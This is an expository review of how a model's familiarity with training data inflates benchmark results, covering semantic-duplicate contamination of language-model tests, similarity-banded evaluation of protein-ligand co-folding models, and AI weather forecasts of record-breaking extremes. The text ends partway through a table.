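Familiar questions may make a model look too good, but models can also fail on questions that look as ordinary as possible. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from November, tested 18 recent models on tasks such as counting the mugs in a photo that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Its 544 prompts form families of four, each made of a newly written question and close variants of it. This applies the idea behind GSM1k to current models, but all the questions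 are new, so there is no public original to compare them with.

The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to succeed consistently, over repeated attempts and across all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. All five scored 100% on a looser measure that allows for failed attempts, so they could solve every family, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, scores on the looser measure were 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than on the strict one.

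Some of this follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time, if its errors are independent. The failures still matter, because errors accumulate in the same way for someone who has a model do the same simple job all day.

The failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would seem absurd to people, so other simple questions would produce fewer errors. It is also unclear how familiar the tasks are to the models, rather than to the people who wrote them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and few training examples may mention details such as the colour of the third letter on a neon sign.

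## Searching an open model's training data for equivalent test questions

Most AI companies keep their training data private, so outsiders have to guess which test questions it contains. The Allen Institute for AI, however, releases its Olmo models together with their full training data, as Willison explains in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for test questions, including versions with completely different wording. Here a test question is familiar if the training data contain it or an equivalent of it, and novel otherwise.

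### What counts as equivalent

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has different wording but the same algorithm or logical structure, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Spiesberger and colleagues call contamination by semantic duplicates "soft".

One of their pairs involves an exercise from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The task is to flatten a nested list, for example to turn [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. MBPP's own solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, takes elements off the end and then reverses the result. A solution to the same problem in Olmo 3's training data goes through the elements in order and repeats the procedure on each inner list. The two programs have hardly a line in common, but a model that has learned either can do the exercise.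 This can happen without a leak of the test, since people can invent similar exercises independently, as an earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), points out.

The definition also covers training problems that are more general than the test question. In another MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The task in the matching training text is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A solution to the second problem solves the first if each 0 becomes +1 and each 1 becomes −1, but the model still has to find that substitution.

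The team sorted 1,150 duplicate pairs from CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and 1,200 from MBPP. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs were near-copies or paraphrases in the same language. Counting a question as familiar only if the model has seen the same problem would therefore give far fewer duplicates.

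### How the search works

The team compared each test question with about 350 million training texts. The 468 CodeForces problems alone produced more than 160 billion pairs, far too many to check with a language model. The team therefore used a method that needs little compute to find promising pairs, and a language model to judge them.

The cheap method relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* measures how closely the directions agree:

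cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives the kind of dissimilarity function that Boult and colleagues' framework requires, so the distance from a test question to its nearest training text can measure the question's novelty.

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of text. This included all the data from Olmo 3's post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, but only a random 1% of the much larger pretraining data. For each MBPP and CodeForces question, they took 100 texts from each of five training datasets, drawn from the 0.1% with the highest cosine similarity to the question. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each text was a duplicate of the question, and the stronger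 Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the texts that Flash marked as duplicates.

Cosine similarity alone would not have identified duplicates reliably. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. Above 0.8 the share was 60% to 85%, so even some of the closest texts were on the same topic without being equivalent. An evaluator who checks only the nearest text would also miss many duplicates, because the nearest text was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, while 75.9% had at least one among their 100 nearest texts.

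To check the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. The model accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered identical or equivalent. When the training problem was the more general of the two, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates.

### How much of each test the training data contain

Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The team regards these shares as lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and the judge produced more false negatives than false positives.

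This is convincing for MBPP. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, so a few mistakes by the judge could not change the result. The CodeForces figure is less secure because a problem counts as contaminated if the judge accepts a single text out of 100 or more. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of texts, it would produce about one false match per problem. It accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the check, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate above 10%. The second model should have removed some false matches, but its instructions were to accept any text that gives significant help with a major part of the test problem, which is a looser standard than the definition.

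The team found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, and no training text had a similarity much above 0.4 to any of them. But at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. The model's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

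### Why standard filters miss equivalent questions

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, a process called decontamination. Most filters look for shared strings, such as a run of 13 words that appears in both a test question and a training text. Rewording a question breaks up these runs. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and applied them to the duplicate pairs they had found.

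| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared string of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared run of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably understate how many duplicates the filters would catch in raw data. The Olmo team had filtered its data before the search began, so many of the easiest duplicates to catch may already have been gone. But the table does describe what remains after filtering, which is what a model learns from.

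String filters are still in use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a group of open models, describes a search of the training data for runs of eight words or word pieces shared with any of 208 benchmarks. The highest contamination rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. The paper describes contamination as rare but notes that the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

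NVIDIA's developers went further with the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), using a procedure much like Spiesberger and colleagues' search. It shortlists pairs of training texts and test questions by both shared strings and embeddings. A language model then decides whether the training text copies or paraphrases the question, or gives away its answer or method. To test this model, the developers generated more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks. It recognised 87.5% of the versions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, with only one false alarm.

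In NVIDIA's own post-training data, the procedure removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. That is far below 76% or 100%, but NVIDIA removed only severe cases and used different benchmarks, and many of Spiesberger and colleagues' pairs share only an algorithm. The procedure shows that it is practical for developers to look for paraphrases, at least in post-training data.

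### Training on duplicates of half a test

Finding equivalent questions in the training data does not show that they raise a model's score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP each in half. They took Olmo 3 Instruct, a finished model with 7 billion parameters, and finetuned it (trained it a little further) on duplicates of one half, using worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on the original questions from both halves.

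The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the same tree of clues, or changed branches of the tree that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they had a language model write alternative solutions. For comparison, they also finetuned the model on texts from Olmo 3's data that had a high cosine similarity to the test questions but were not duplicates.

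Each test also used a different benchmark from a related field as a control. If training on duplicates of one half raised the score on the other half but not on the control, the team called the result shallow generalisation, meaning that the model had improved at that kind of question but not at the wider skill.

| Test and training material | Correct, half with duplicates | Correct, other half | Correct, control |
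|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no finetuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MuSR: similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic: no finetuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
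| ZebraLogic: similar texts | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP: no finetuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP: similar texts | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The results differ across the three tests. On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy equally on both halves, by about 20 points. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped on both halves but semantic duplicates did not, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Many ZebraLogic puzzles in the half not used for duplicates were already in Olmo 3's training data, which makes the two halves harder to compare. On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the copied questions, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves. Semantic duplicates also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by nearly 12 points,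 so the improvement was not limited to MBPP.

That leaves MuSR as the clearest case of shallow generalisation, but its control, TrueDetective, is weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective and guessing scores about 24%, so a moderate improvement in detective reasoning might not show up. ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The experiments are good evidence that practice on one half of a test can help with the other half, but much weaker evidence that the benefit is limited to that test.

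The MuSR gains may also come less from training on equivalent questions than from learning from good examples how to work through this type of story. Accuracy rose as much on the unseen mysteries as on the seen ones, although the model had trained on no equivalents of the unseen ones. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the worked solutions, accuracy rose to about 82% instead of 86%.

The comparison with similar texts was meant to rule out the possibility that any related material would have the same effect as semantic duplicates. It can't do that for MuSR, because the training data contained nothing resembling these mysteries and the "similar" texts were not very similar. MBPP provides a fairer comparison because the data contain many short programming exercises. Similar texts raised MBPP accuracy by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error, while semantic duplicates raised it by 7.2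 points on the unseen half.

### A realistic number of duplicates

Finetuning only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so the team also tried a more realistic number of duplicates per question. They had found that about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given MBPP question were duplicates of it, which is about 4 per 10,000 texts. They therefore took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. In another version, the 500 replacements were exact copies. They then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each version, going through the data ten times.

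The table shows their final results converted to failure rates. The gap is the failure rate on the other 125 mysteries minus the rate on the duplicated ones.

| Model | Training data | Wrong, duplicated mysteries | Wrong, other mysteries | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | No duplicates | 47.5% | 49.0% | 1.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 30.6% | 37.6% | 7.0 |
| | Exact duplicates | 24.5% | 48.8% | 24.3 |
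| Qwen3 8B | No duplicates | 39.6% | 41.0% | 1.4 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 26.4% | 31.1% | 4.7 |
| | Exact duplicates | 0.8% | 34.4% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No duplicates | 37.7% | 36.7% | −1.0 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 22.4% | 25.3% | 2.9 |
| | Exact duplicates | 0.0% | 25.0% | 25.0 |

On the mysteries without duplicates, models trained on semantic duplicates of the other mysteries scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on no duplicates. The evidence is stronger for the two Qwen models than for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 showed no benefit halfway through training, and part of its final lead came from a decline in the version trained without duplicates.

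The dose is only partly realistic, because it is based on the rate found for MBPP, whose exercises appear all over the internet, whereas the search found no equivalents of MuSR questions. The experiment therefore estimates how much MuSR scores would rise if murder mysteries of this type were as common in training data as beginners' programming exercises.

### What this does to the familiar–novel gap

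Suppose an evaluator knows which mysteries have duplicates in the training data and reports results for the two groups separately. With exact copies, the groups differ by 24 to 34 points, an obvious gap. With semantic duplicates, the gap is only 3 to 7 points, because the training also helped with the mysteries that had no duplicate. The evaluator would report that Qwen3.5 fails on 25.3% of novel mysteries and conclude that novelty hardly matters. Without training on the duplicates, the same model fails on 36.7% of those novel mysteries.

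A rewritten test such as GSM1k has the same weakness, since its writers deliberately imitated the original. If a model scores nearly as well on the rewritten test, it gained little from having seen the original questions, but its performance on types of question it never trained on remains untested.

Mislabelling makes the problem worse. Most evaluators cannot search the training data, so they treat a question as novel if it was kept out of training or is recent. Let *q* be the share of these supposedly novel questions that have an equivalent in the training data, and suppose that the model fails on them at the familiar rate *f*. If *n* is the failure rate on the questions that really are novel, the evaluator will measure

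(1 − *q*) · *n* + *q* · *f*

Subtracting *f* leaves a measured gap of (1 − *q*) · (*n* − *f*). If *q* is 76%, as in the CodeForces search, the measured gap is about a quarter of the true one. The 4.9-point gap in the first section's worked example would shrink to 1.2 points. This is close to a worst case, because a model will not have learned from every equivalent question in its data.

Whether an inflated score is misleading depends on who uses it. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may now be trying to include every common task in training, rather than aiming for generalisation to unfamiliar tasks. An MBPP score is a fair guide for someone who wants a model to write short list-processing functions, and the thousands of similar exercises in the training data help make the model useful to them. The score is too optimistic for a company whose code is unlike anything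 on the internet. The researchers also stress that their results do not show recent progress on benchmarks to be illusory, only that part of it may be shallow.

One remedy they recommend is to also publish the model's score on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which it already does much better than guessing. If only the first score rises, the improvement may be shallow.

### Other ways to measure similarity to training data

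In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used open training data to report separate results for questions whose answers appeared in the data and questions whose answers did not. They studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each question in two sets of factual questions, a keyword search found candidate documents, and a language model checked whether any of them actually answered it. About 66% of the questions in one set and 71% in the other had an answer in the data.

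Without any help, a model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the familiar questions in the first set and 0.8% of the novel ones. A model can hardly recall a fact that was not in its training data, so the more interesting test gave the models a passage containing the answer. On the second set, one of the largest models then got 77.9% of familiar questions and 73.7% of novel ones right, as graded by a language model. When Gu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact expected words, the figures were 72.1% and 61.0%. The gap was about 4 or 11 points, depending on the grading. Some of it may reflect difficulty, because facts that many web pages mention are often easier to recognise.

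Developers can also publish how similar a test is to the training data, without reporting separate scores for familiar and novel questions. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) does this for a set of decision-making questions. The typical test question had a similarity of 0.240 to its nearest training question, compared with 0.555 for training questions the developers had set aside. Their measure compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight, so a thoroughly paraphrased question could still look novel. The developers say they cannot rule out this kind of overlap.

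Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured the novelty of a model's outputs, rather than of test questions, in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They defined novelty as the smallest cosine distance (1 − cosine similarity) between an output and any training text, and searched the entire pretraining data of two small model families.

Raw similarity depends on a text's length and subject, so the same value can mean different things for a short maths problem and a long story. Their method therefore divides each output's similarity to the training data by the typical similarity of human-written texts of the same length that were not in that data. A result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as new human writing is. An evaluator could calibrate test questions in the same way before sorting them into bands of similarity. Some chemists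 already report results in such bands.

### Whether the results carry over to larger and closed models

The finetuned models had at most 9 billion parameters, and there are reasons to expect both larger and smaller effects in the leading models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how different texts change a model during training. In weak models, the changes caused by a document and its translation were no more alike than those caused by two unrelated documents. They were much more alike in more capable models, so an equivalent question may act more like an exact copy as models become more capable. The researchers also embedded 192 million web documents and found that close neighbours are more common in very large collections than the trend in smaller ones predicts.

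*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* gives a reason to expect smaller effects. In its experiments, models of up to 1.6 billion parameters could forget test questions seen 144 times if their total training data was more than five times what a standard rule recommends for their size. Many modern models are trained on more than that. But the experiments only covered exact copies of test questions. Forgetting also requires a lot of further training, and little follows the last stages of post-training, where Spiesberger and colleagues found many of their duplicates.

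Nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can run this search on its training data. Closed models' training data are larger than Olmo 3's and often include text that developers rephrased by machine, so equivalents may be more common, though better filtering could make them rarer. In a funding application on Manifund, a site for research grants, members of the team proposed an experiment that needs no access to the training data. They would write a large set of new problems, publish half, wait until developers had probably trained on it, and then test models on the private half.

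## Reporting protein and drug predictions by similarity to known structures

Most drugs are small molecules that bind in a pocket in a protein. Chemists call the small molecule a ligand, the protein and ligand together a complex, and the ligand's position and shape in the pocket its pose. Knowing the pose helps them decide which part of a molecule to change, but measuring it in the laboratory is slow. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the pose from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. They output coordinates for the atoms of both.

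Evaluators score a prediction by lining up the predicted pocket with the measured one and calculating the typical distance between matching ligand atoms (the root mean square deviation). A prediction usually counts as a success if this distance is below 2 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.

The models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. A complex is familiar if it resembles one that was in the archive before the training cutoff. Resemblance comes in degrees, so some evaluators sort complexes into bands of similarity instead of just familiar and novel.

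### How the benchmark measures similarity

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. It has 2,600 complexes that the archive released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. A successful prediction must have an error below 2 ångströms and, because co-folding models also predict the protein, must get the contacts between protein and ligand right. About 8% of all predictions met the error limit but failed on the contacts.

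For each test complex *x*, the team searched the archive for the most similar training complex *t*. The search resembles the embedding search for equivalent exam questions, but compares shapes instead of texts:

similarity(*x*) = 100 × max over *t* of [overlap(*x*, *t*) × coverage(*x*, *t*)]

The overlap, a measure called SuCOS, runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the two ligands, laid on top of each other in their poses, fill the same space and have similar chemical features in the same places. Coverage is the share of the amino acids around the test ligand that line up with amino acids around the training ligand. The two are multiplied so that a training complex counts as similar only if it has a similar pose in a similar pocket. For example, if the overlap is 0.9 and half of the pocket lines up, the similarity is 45 out of 100.

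By this measure, most new complexes are not very novel. Three-quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older benchmark that also relies on dates. Walters explains in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that crystallographers often deposit structures similar or identical to earlier ones. Dates can also be ambiguous. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) count 584 benchmark systems deposited before the cutoff but released after it, so a developer who selects training data by deposit date could train on them.

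### Success rates from the top band to the bottom

According to Walters, the models' success rate falls almost in a straight line as similarity decreases. Most co-folding studies report success rates of 80–90%, but the models drop noticeably below that once similarity is under 80. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports that in the lowest similarity band, from 0 to 20, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 28.9% of ligands, ESMFold2 on 27.8%, Protenix on 21.1% and OpenDDE on 15.6%.

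With these rates, the average depends heavily on the mix of complexes. The table combines the number of complexes in each band, from Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, with assumed success rates. The assumed rates fall linearly from 85% in the top band to 29% in the lowest, based on each band's midpoint.

| Similarity to nearest training complex | Complexes | Assumed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 477 | 85.0% |
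| 70–80 | 328 | 74.5% |
| 60–70 | 364 | 67.5% |
| 50–60 | 301 | 60.5% |
| 40–50 | 272 | 53.5% |
| 30–40 | 149 | 46.5% |
| 20–30 | 106 | 39.5% |
| 0–20 | 76 | 29.0% |

The model's average success rate over all 2,073 complexes is 65%. It succeeds 81% of the time for a company that works on variations of known drugs and stays within the top two bands, but 42% of the time for one that works on new kinds of target and draws equally from the four lowest bands. Each tenth of the work that moves from the top band to the bottom one lowers the average by 5.6 percentage points.

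The mix of familiar and novel test complexes also changes when a developer adds training data. Boltz-2 has a later training cutoff than Boltz-1 and was trained on more than 25,000 additional archive entries. Škrinjar and colleagues recalculated the similarities for the later cutoff and found more test complexes in the high-similarity bands, but no clear improvement on unfamiliar ones. A model like this can get a higher average score simply because fewer of the test complexes are novel to it.

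Developers' headline averages hide weaker performance on complexes unlike the training data. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its model, also called Pearl, has a success rate of 85.2% on Runs N' Poses, against 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. These figures use a different rule for success, which checks the distance and whether the pose is physically possible. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, points out that Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3 still struggle with complexes unlike those they were trained on.

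In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, which succeeded on 50% of the lowest band, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3, according to Clinical Laboratory International's account of the company's technical report. In one example from Isomorphic Labs, IsoDDE correctly predicted a ligand in a pocket that is hidden until the ligand binds, and AlphaFold 3 did not. The system is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that developers of open tools have to guess how it works. The bands measure distance from public structures, so if the company also trained on private ones, some of these complexes may have been less novel to IsoDDE.

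### Memory or difficulty

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether complexes in the low bands are harder to predict by using a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a given pocket by estimating the physical forces between them. They gave it the measured shape of the protein and kept the best of its 25 poses. It did about equally well in every band, while AlphaFold 3's success fell as similarity decreased, even when they kept the best of its 25 predictions. The docking program had an unrealistic advantage, since nobody knows the exact shape of the pocket before measuring the complex. But its steady results suggest that the physics of binding is no harder in the low bands.

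Another comparison suggests memorization more directly. For each test complex, the team took the most similar training complex, copied its ligand's pose as far as the two ligands matched, and adjusted the result to avoid clashes. In the high-similarity bands, this simple method did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, especially when success was judged by distance alone.

High similarity doesn't guarantee success either, because a small chemical change can alter the pose. Walters describes an experiment in which Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids around a ligand with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removing most of what held the ligand in place. AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand in nearly the same position. In one of the three proteins tested, the error rose only from 0.4 to 0.7 ångströms. The model seems to have matched the altered protein to the original and placed the ligand where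 it usually goes.

### Which kind of similarity matters

Calculating the Runs N' Poses score requires the measured pose, so a chemist with a new molecule can't find out which band it belongs to. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler measures on seven models. The models' top predictions were correct 80.8% of the time for the tenth of complexes whose ligands were chemically most similar to training ligands, and 24.9% of the time for the least similar tenth. Protein sequence similarity was the least informative measure tested.

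In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) found nearly the reverse for a different task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds. They grouped proteins into families with similar sequences and counted each family's structures in PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured binding strengths. For each family size, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured strength, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They used only complexes within a fixed range of strengths, because correlations tend to be higher when the measured values are more spread out.

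Nesso-1 and Boltz-2 are co-folding models that also predict binding strength. The control is a simple statistical model tested on a family left out of its training data.

| Structures in the protein's family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 2–5 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 6–20 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 21–80 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 81–300 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
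| 301 or more | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Both co-folding models were much more accurate on large families, and the control was not. In families with five structures or fewer, the control beat Nesso-1. (The Boltz-2 figures are less certain because they cover only 583 complexes before the restriction on binding strength.)

Ligand similarity had no detectable effect on Nesso-1's errors once the analysis included family size. Within small families, Nesso-1 was somewhat more accurate on unfamiliar ligands. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues think this may be because familiar ligands often belong to a series of close variants, which are hard to rank. They tested only one measure of ligand similarity and do not rule out an effect of other chemical features.

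The two results are compatible because predicting pose and predicting binding strength are different tasks. Proteins in a family often bind their ligands with similar strength, so a model can make a reasonable guess at binding strength from the family's average without considering the ligand, but that average contains no information about where the atoms go. Predicting the average gave a correlation of 0.56 on a random split of the data, close to Nesso-1's 0.59 over all its complexes.

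The benchmarks also differ in what they vary. In Runs N' Poses, even complexes in the 30–40 band share, on average, more than 60% of their protein sequence with their nearest training complex. Most of the novelty is therefore in the pose, so unfamiliar proteins have less chance to affect the results. In MIRAGE, the main complexes all date from 2019 or earlier, so the models may have trained on any of them. A family with only one member is therefore rare in the first section's sense, but not necessarily novel to the models.

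Protein families can also affect pose prediction. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested it on 50 proteins without relatives in the collection and 50 from the largest families. Boltz-2 succeeded on 2% of the first group and 66% of the second when it received only the protein's own sequence. When it also received related sequences from other organisms, as co-folding models normally do, it succeeded on 46% and 66%. Much of the gap in the first test therefore came from the lack of related sequences, which the user could supply.

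The remaining gap may partly exist because proteins without relatives are harder to predict. A conventional docking program, smina, succeeded on 62% of these proteins and 86% of those from large families, although it wasn't trained on either group. The docking program in Runs N' Poses had level results across similarity, so a check on difficulty for one kind of similarity can't be assumed to hold for another. The smina figures can't be subtracted from Boltz-2's, because smina was given the measured shape of the protein.

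### Choosing an axis

An evaluator therefore has to choose which kind of similarity to measure for each task. BLOPIG's *A more robust way to split data for protein-ligand tasks* gives an example. For a program that fits ligands into a fixed protein, a similar protein in the training data may not matter if its pocket is very different. It does matter for a co-folding model, because the model also has to predict the protein's structure.

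An evaluator can test a proposed axis by checking whether failures become more common along it and whether difficulty explains the increase. If two axes are plausible, the evaluator can report both in a table, as MIRAGE does for family size and ligand similarity. Averaging them into one score could hide the effect of whichever matters. An axis is more useful if users can calculate it before they know the answer, even if it predicts failures less well.

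Results can also differ between proteins. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested new ligands on a single protein and found that co-folding could reproduce poses even for ligands unlike those in training. AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of the correct position in 94% of cases. This criterion is looser than the usual one because a ligand can meet it while facing the wrong way.

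No single measure explains every result. Broster and colleagues found that every prediction by every model was correct for one complex with a similarity of only 4.6, while four of six models produced no correct prediction for another with a similarity of 90.2. Agreement among a model's 25 predictions for the same complex was a better guide to success than any similarity measure they tested. A randomly chosen success had an 87% chance of scoring higher on agreement than a randomly chosen failure, compared with 77% for the Runs N' Poses score. Agreement helps a chemist decide which predictions to trust, but it doesn't identify which kinds of complex are missing from a test.

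### What bands add, and how few cases they contain

Dividing the complexes in the first table at a similarity of 50 gives success rates of 73% for familiar complexes and 46% for novel ones, a gap of 27 points. Dividing them at 20 widens the gap to 38 points. When results are reported in similarity bands, readers can choose the cutoff they need or weight the bands to match their own work.

Bands also show how performance declines as similarity falls. If success stayed at 85% down to a similarity of 50 and then collapsed, a chemist could rely on the model above 50 and ignore it below. A steady decline would provide no such cutoff. A two-way split can't distinguish these patterns, and its figure for novel complexes mostly reflects the less novel ones, because nearly half of the complexes below 50 in the table are in the 40–50 band and only an eighth are in the lowest.

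Dividing results by similarity leaves very few cases in the most novel band. Jang and colleagues had 90 ligands in theirs, so AlphaFold 3's 28.9% means 26 successes, one more than ESMFold2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 39%, which includes the 23.3% from Isomorphic Labs' report. Narrowing it to three points either side would take nearly 900 ligands. Ligands this novel are becoming harder to find, because each structure added to the archive is one more that later complexes can resemble. Škrinjar and colleagues found markedly fewer complexes in the low-similarity bands when they moved the cutoff from 2021 to 2023.

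## Weather forecasts for record-breaking events

Novelty is easier to define for weather than for protein complexes, where chemists can disagree about which kind of similarity makes a complex familiar. A temperature is novel to an AI forecasting model if it exceeds every value for that place and month in the model's training period. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 244,450 grid squares covering the Earth's land outside Antarctica. For each square, they found the highest temperature from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month, and counted any later temperature above that value as a heat record. They defined cold and wind records the same way.

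Anyone with the same archive can check this definition, but it misses days with an unprecedented combination of temperature and wind if neither sets a record on its own. Records are also local, so a record-breaking event may not be new to an AI model trained on global data. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but other countries had already had many days that hot.

### Physics-based and AI forecasts

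A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves the equations of atmospheric motion step by step. AI models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models are usually compared with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They need far less computing power than physics-based models, and weather services already use them.

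The equations of motion still apply when weather breaks a historical record, but a pattern learned from past weather may not. This matters for safety because public warnings are based on forecasts. Zhang and colleagues point out that people prepare for the extremes of recent decades, so events that far exceed those extremes tend to do especially large damage. Such events are also becoming more common. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that heat records on land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

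### The 2026 global assessment

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on temperature and wind speed near the ground. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in the 2020 data, counting each grid square at each time separately. Only about one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record, so by the mixture formula, even large errors on heat records hardly change a model's average error.

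Across all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did not for temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). Results for 2018 were similar. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were, with temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

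Van Velthoven and colleagues recalculated the errors for 2020 on a coarser grid. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) for forecasts two days ahead, in metres per second for wind and degrees Celsius for temperature. The first four columns of figures use ERA5 as the true weather, and the last uses ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts.

| Model | Wind, all cases | Wind records | Temperature, all cases | Heat records | Same heat records, ECMWF analysis |
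|---|---|---|---|---|---|
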